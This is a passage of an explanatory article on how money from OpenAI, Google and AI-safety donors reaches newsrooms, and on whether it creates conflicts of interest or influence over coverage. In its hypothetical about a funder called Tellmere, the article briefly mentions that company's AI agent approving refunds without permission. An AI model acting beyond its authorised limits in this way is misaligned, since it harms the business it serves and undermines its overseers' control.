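The published terms contain nothing about how newsrooms should cover OpenAI. The Lenfest funding also did not include a licence to use the newspapers' articles, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The People-First grants have the fewest conditions. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) describes them as unrestricted and says that applicants' choice of AI provider won't affect the decision, so a newsroom could spend its grant on a reporter who investigates OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside advisers reviewed the applications in the first round, but OpenAI's board made the final decisions.

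OpenAI still gets something in return. Of the $28 million in the three grants with a published split, $13 million is in credits, which are useful only to newsrooms that use OpenAI's products. The AJP also set up a studio to help newsrooms try out AI. Sarabeth Berman, the AJP's chief executive, hoped this would create a "feedback loop" between OpenAI and local journalism, according to Axios' *OpenAI strikes $5 million-plus local news deal* (2023). In the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026), a newsletter editor in North Carolina describes building a translation process "just by talking with ChatGPT". This made his newsletter easier to produce and gave OpenAI a satisfied user.

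Tofel suspects that OpenAI sees these grants as marketing and public relations that might also soften demands for regulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), Tom Rubin, who handles the company's relations with publishers, says the grants serve its mission and are not a commercial necessity.

People who have worked in the funded programmes report little pressure. Werdmuller (2026), in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, recalls hiring two AI fellows when he was ProPublica's senior director of technology, and says he never felt he had to give up the newsroom's "extremely careful approach" to AI. Because of his role, his account is better evidence of how ProPublica used AI than of how it covered AI companies.

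OpenAI also pays directly for reporters at Axios. In January 2025 it agreed to fund four new Axios local newsrooms for three years. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, called the amount "significant" but would not disclose it, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). In December 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay for 14 more, which will create over 20 reporting jobs, according to Axios's own report, *OpenAI funds Axios Local expansion to 14 new markets* (Fischer, 2026).

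Axios regularly interviews the heads of OpenAI and its rivals, and VandeHei was one of the two people who interviewed Dario Amodei about job losses. When Axios broke the news of the AJP's renewed grant, it rightly disclosed its own agreement with OpenAI at the end of the story. But the story quoted only Rubin, from the company giving the money, and Berman, from the organisation receiving it.

### Payment for articles

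In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for the right to use its articles, either to train models or to answer users' questions. Under the Guardian's February 2025 deal with OpenAI, ChatGPT can show extended summaries of the newspaper's reporting, with credit to the Guardian and links to the original articles. The deal also gave Guardian staff the business version of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) announced the deal without giving a price.

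CNN signed a multiyear agreement with Google in October 2026. Google will pay to use more of CNN's reporting in its AI products (Katz, 2026, *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*). Axios and the Financial Times are in the same programme, which Google says includes more than 400 publications. Katz points out that a publisher can be paid for its journalism without gaining any more control over how readers find it.

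Licence fees from AI companies may be overdue payment for publishers' work. Publishers argue that the companies have been using it without permission, and several have sued. The Guardian's finance chief presented its deal as recognition of the newspaper's intellectual property rights. An outlet that accepts fair payment for its archive owes the buyer no favours, just as it owes none to a subscriber.

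But a large customer can be hard to replace. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, has a $250 million deal with OpenAI, according to *Media Capture*, a report by MediaJustice, a group that campaigns against concentrated media ownership. MediaJustice argues that such deals tie newsrooms' income to the growth of an industry they are supposed to cover critically.

Lawsuits create a conflict of interest in the opposite direction. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and would benefit from winning. It also licenses articles to Amazon, which competes with OpenAI. A suspicious reader could therefore attribute a harsh Times story about OpenAI to the lawsuit and a gentle one about Amazon to the licence. But a reader could find an explanation like this for any story, so it isn't evidence that a particular story was biased.

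### The Atlantic's chief executive and his podcast

The Atlantic, an American magazine, also has a deal with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, runs the business side and hosts a podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, on which he has interviewed Sam Altman. In October 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the podcast had caused friction at the top of the magazine (Max Tani's *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (2026)).

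In the media newsletter article *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, Owens (2026) quotes the main complaint from staff, who told Semafor that Thompson's bookings were undercutting the newsroom's own efforts, whether or not he meant them to. Four people familiar with the matter described tension between Thompson and the magazine's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg.

The staff have a practical point, because an executive who has just spent an hour with The Atlantic's chief executive may see no need to talk to one of its reporters, who would ask about lawsuits and security failures. The executive still gets the benefit of the magazine's name. Thompson also has a conflict of interest that an ordinary interviewer would not, because he is responsible for the income of a company that OpenAI pays. The podcast itself earns sponsorship money, and the Webby Awards' *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*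 (2026) lists Atlantic Re:think, the magazine's studio for advertisers, as the entrant.

No reported complaint alleges that Thompson has influenced what The Atlantic prints, and none of this means that he has. Goldberg answers to the magazine's board, not to Thompson. In an interview for Long Lead's *Running on AI*, Thompson said he had "no idea" what the magazine would publish that day, and that it could run a story attacking its biggest advertisers. Owens finds the podcast harmless. He notes that Thompson begins each episode by explaining that it is separate from the newsroom, and that the sponsorship money goes to The Atlantic, not to Thompson.

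Two months before the dispute became public, the magazine published "It May Be Time to Panic About AI" by Matteo Wong. Wong had been reporting on dangerous mistakes by the biggest AI companies, according to WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue*. The podcast may have affected the newsroom's access, but it didn't stop the newsroom from publishing the article.

### Reporters paid by people who worry about AI

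Donors worried about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to spend several months in established newsrooms. TIME has hosted four fellows, and Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have also taken part. Tarbell's backers include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to Anthropic.

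In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had helped to fund the reporter's fellowship, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

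OpenAI was right that readers should have known. But the complaint did not weaken the article's central claim, which anyone could check by asking the non-profits for the letters. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

Other critics object to the whole arrangement, saying newsrooms are accepting free labour from people with an ideology and so tilting their coverage of one of the biggest stories in the world. Tani, Semafor's media editor, sees some merit in this. He thinks editors might hesitate to accept reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view when so few people trust the news. Semafor itself had hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

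Tarbell replies that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at three of the host companies, who wouldn't speak on the record, said that the fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Tani credits fellows with scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The critical stories about Anthropic are the strongest evidence here of the fellows' independence, because a fellow writing to please Coefficient Giving would have had a reason to avoid criticizing that company.

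In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, after giving about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. The first two grants gave the public broadcaster NPR $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk covering power and influence. If Tarbell keeps to its schedule, it will spend about $8 million a year, roughly the rate at which OpenAI has given newsrooms cash since its first grant in 2023.

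Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks the newsrooms it funds to disclose its support. These policies partly address Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that readers hear too little about who pays for warnings about AI. The disclosure request works only if newsrooms comply, and NBC disclosed Tarbell's support after OpenAI complained.

### How money could change a story

A newsroom has a conflict of interest when it has a reason to please someone it is supposed to judge. Influence means that the money changed its coverage. A contract or donor list is enough to show a conflict, but it can't show influence.

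A funder could influence coverage without ever contacting the newsroom about a story. Suppose Tellmere gives the Courier $90,000 a year for three years to pay a reporter who covers how local businesses use technology. The reporter spends most of the grant period on shops and clinics that are trying out new software, because that is what the Courier proposed in its application. Nobody has time to cover the call-centre staff who have lost their jobs. Four months before the grant runs out, a former engineer offers the paper records showing that Tellmere's agent approved refunds without permission. The editor believes the story but keeps wanting more sources and decides it can wait until spring, and Tellmere renews the grant in February while the story is still on hold.

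The Courier's readers have lost out, even though Tellmere never asked for anything. The grant steered the reporter towards some subjects and away from others. The editor demanded more proof than usual, perhaps without noticing, and the grant's approaching renewal made delay seem sensible. This kind of influence is hard to prove because the editor might have asked for the extra sources even without the grant.

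Influence over the choice of subjects is the easiest of these effects to see in grants, because funders announce their priorities. Tarbell's include the leading AI companies and their influence on American politics. OpenAI's programmes mostly pay newsrooms to use AI. Tarbell can therefore get more scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI more use of AI in newsrooms, without editing any articles.

How much a newsroom depends on a grant varies with its size. The average People-First grant in 2026 was about $307,000, which would be nearly a third of a $1 million annual budget but less than 4 percent of an $8 million one. The fund planned to favour organisations with budgets between those amounts.

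AI companies might also end their support for newsrooms one day. Berman agreed in 2023 that this was "totally a possibility", according to CJR, which compared OpenAI's grants with earlier ones from Google and Meta. Meta had already wound down most of its grants. Tofel expects OpenAI's funding to end eventually and advises newsrooms not to build their budgets on it. Axios plans to use advertising to sustain its first four OpenAI-funded newsrooms if OpenAI stops paying after three years.

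### What protects a newsroom

The oldest protection is to separate the people who raise money from the people who choose stories, as with Goldberg's independence from Thompson. Tarbell says it has two such barriers, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms. These barriers can block instructions, but reporters can still know who pays because outlets announce their deals publicly.

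If an intermediary such as the AJP chooses which newsrooms get grants, OpenAI can't easily punish one of them for an unwelcome story. But a note telling readers that the AJP supported a new tool could be true and still omit OpenAI, so Tofel wants newsrooms to name the AI company as well.

An organisation with several funders can more easily cope with losing one. The AJP's studio has also received $1.6 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. By contrast, OpenAI is the only funder of the latest round of Lenfest's programme, although Microsoft helped to pay for the original, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*.

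Tofel's last and most demanding suggestion is that newsrooms that take AI companies' money should spend correspondingly more on investigating them. He trusts most editors to stay independent because he has seen them do it, but he thinks the temptation grows with the size of the gift. He wants journalists to call out colleagues who give in.

### Does the coverage change?

MediaJustice says that newsrooms dependent on money from technology companies are less likely to investigate those companies. In its summary, it compares them to newspapers in the 1960s that relied on cigarette advertising and, it says, were slow to report the dangers of smoking. The comparison makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't measure how funded newsrooms cover AI.

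Outlets with financial ties to OpenAI have published several damaging stories about it. The Wall Street Journal first reported Jacob Coxon's resignation and his accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic, despite News Corp's $250 million deal with OpenAI. The Atlantic published Wong's article. TIME, which licenses its work to OpenAI, gave space in its Person of the Year story to parents who blame ChatGPT for their son's death.

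These examples rule out the simple theory that a deal buys silence. They are weaker evidence against a subtler effect on coverage, because nobody outside those newsrooms knows which other stories they dropped or delayed. They also come from large national outlets with other income and reputations to protect. A local newsroom with ten employees and a People-First grant is in a weaker position, and the AI story most likely to test its independence is a proposed data centre nearby.

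In the clearest documented case of a complaint changing a published story, NBC added a disclosure after pressure from OpenAI. The money involved came from OpenAI's critics, and the story should have included the disclosure from the start.

To look for the subtler effect, researchers would need to count missing stories as well as assess the tone of published ones. They could list damaging events at OpenAI, such as security breaches, lawsuits and resignations, and record which outlets reported each one within a week. Outlets with deals might cover fewer of these events simply because they have fewer technology reporters, so the researchers would also check how the same outlets covered similar events at Anthropic, which by Tofel's account has not given newsrooms money. They could also compare each outlet's coverage before and after its deal. The Guardian's cautious article about Altman's "virtual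 employees", for example, would count as earlier coverage because it appeared about six weeks before the paper signed with OpenAI.

Researchers would also have to disclose their own funding. In 2023 OpenAI gave a grant to help launch a New York University journalism ethics programme that studies AI and journalism, among other things, according to OpenAI (2026). When Tani asked a leading expert on ethics in non-profit media about the Tarbell fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.
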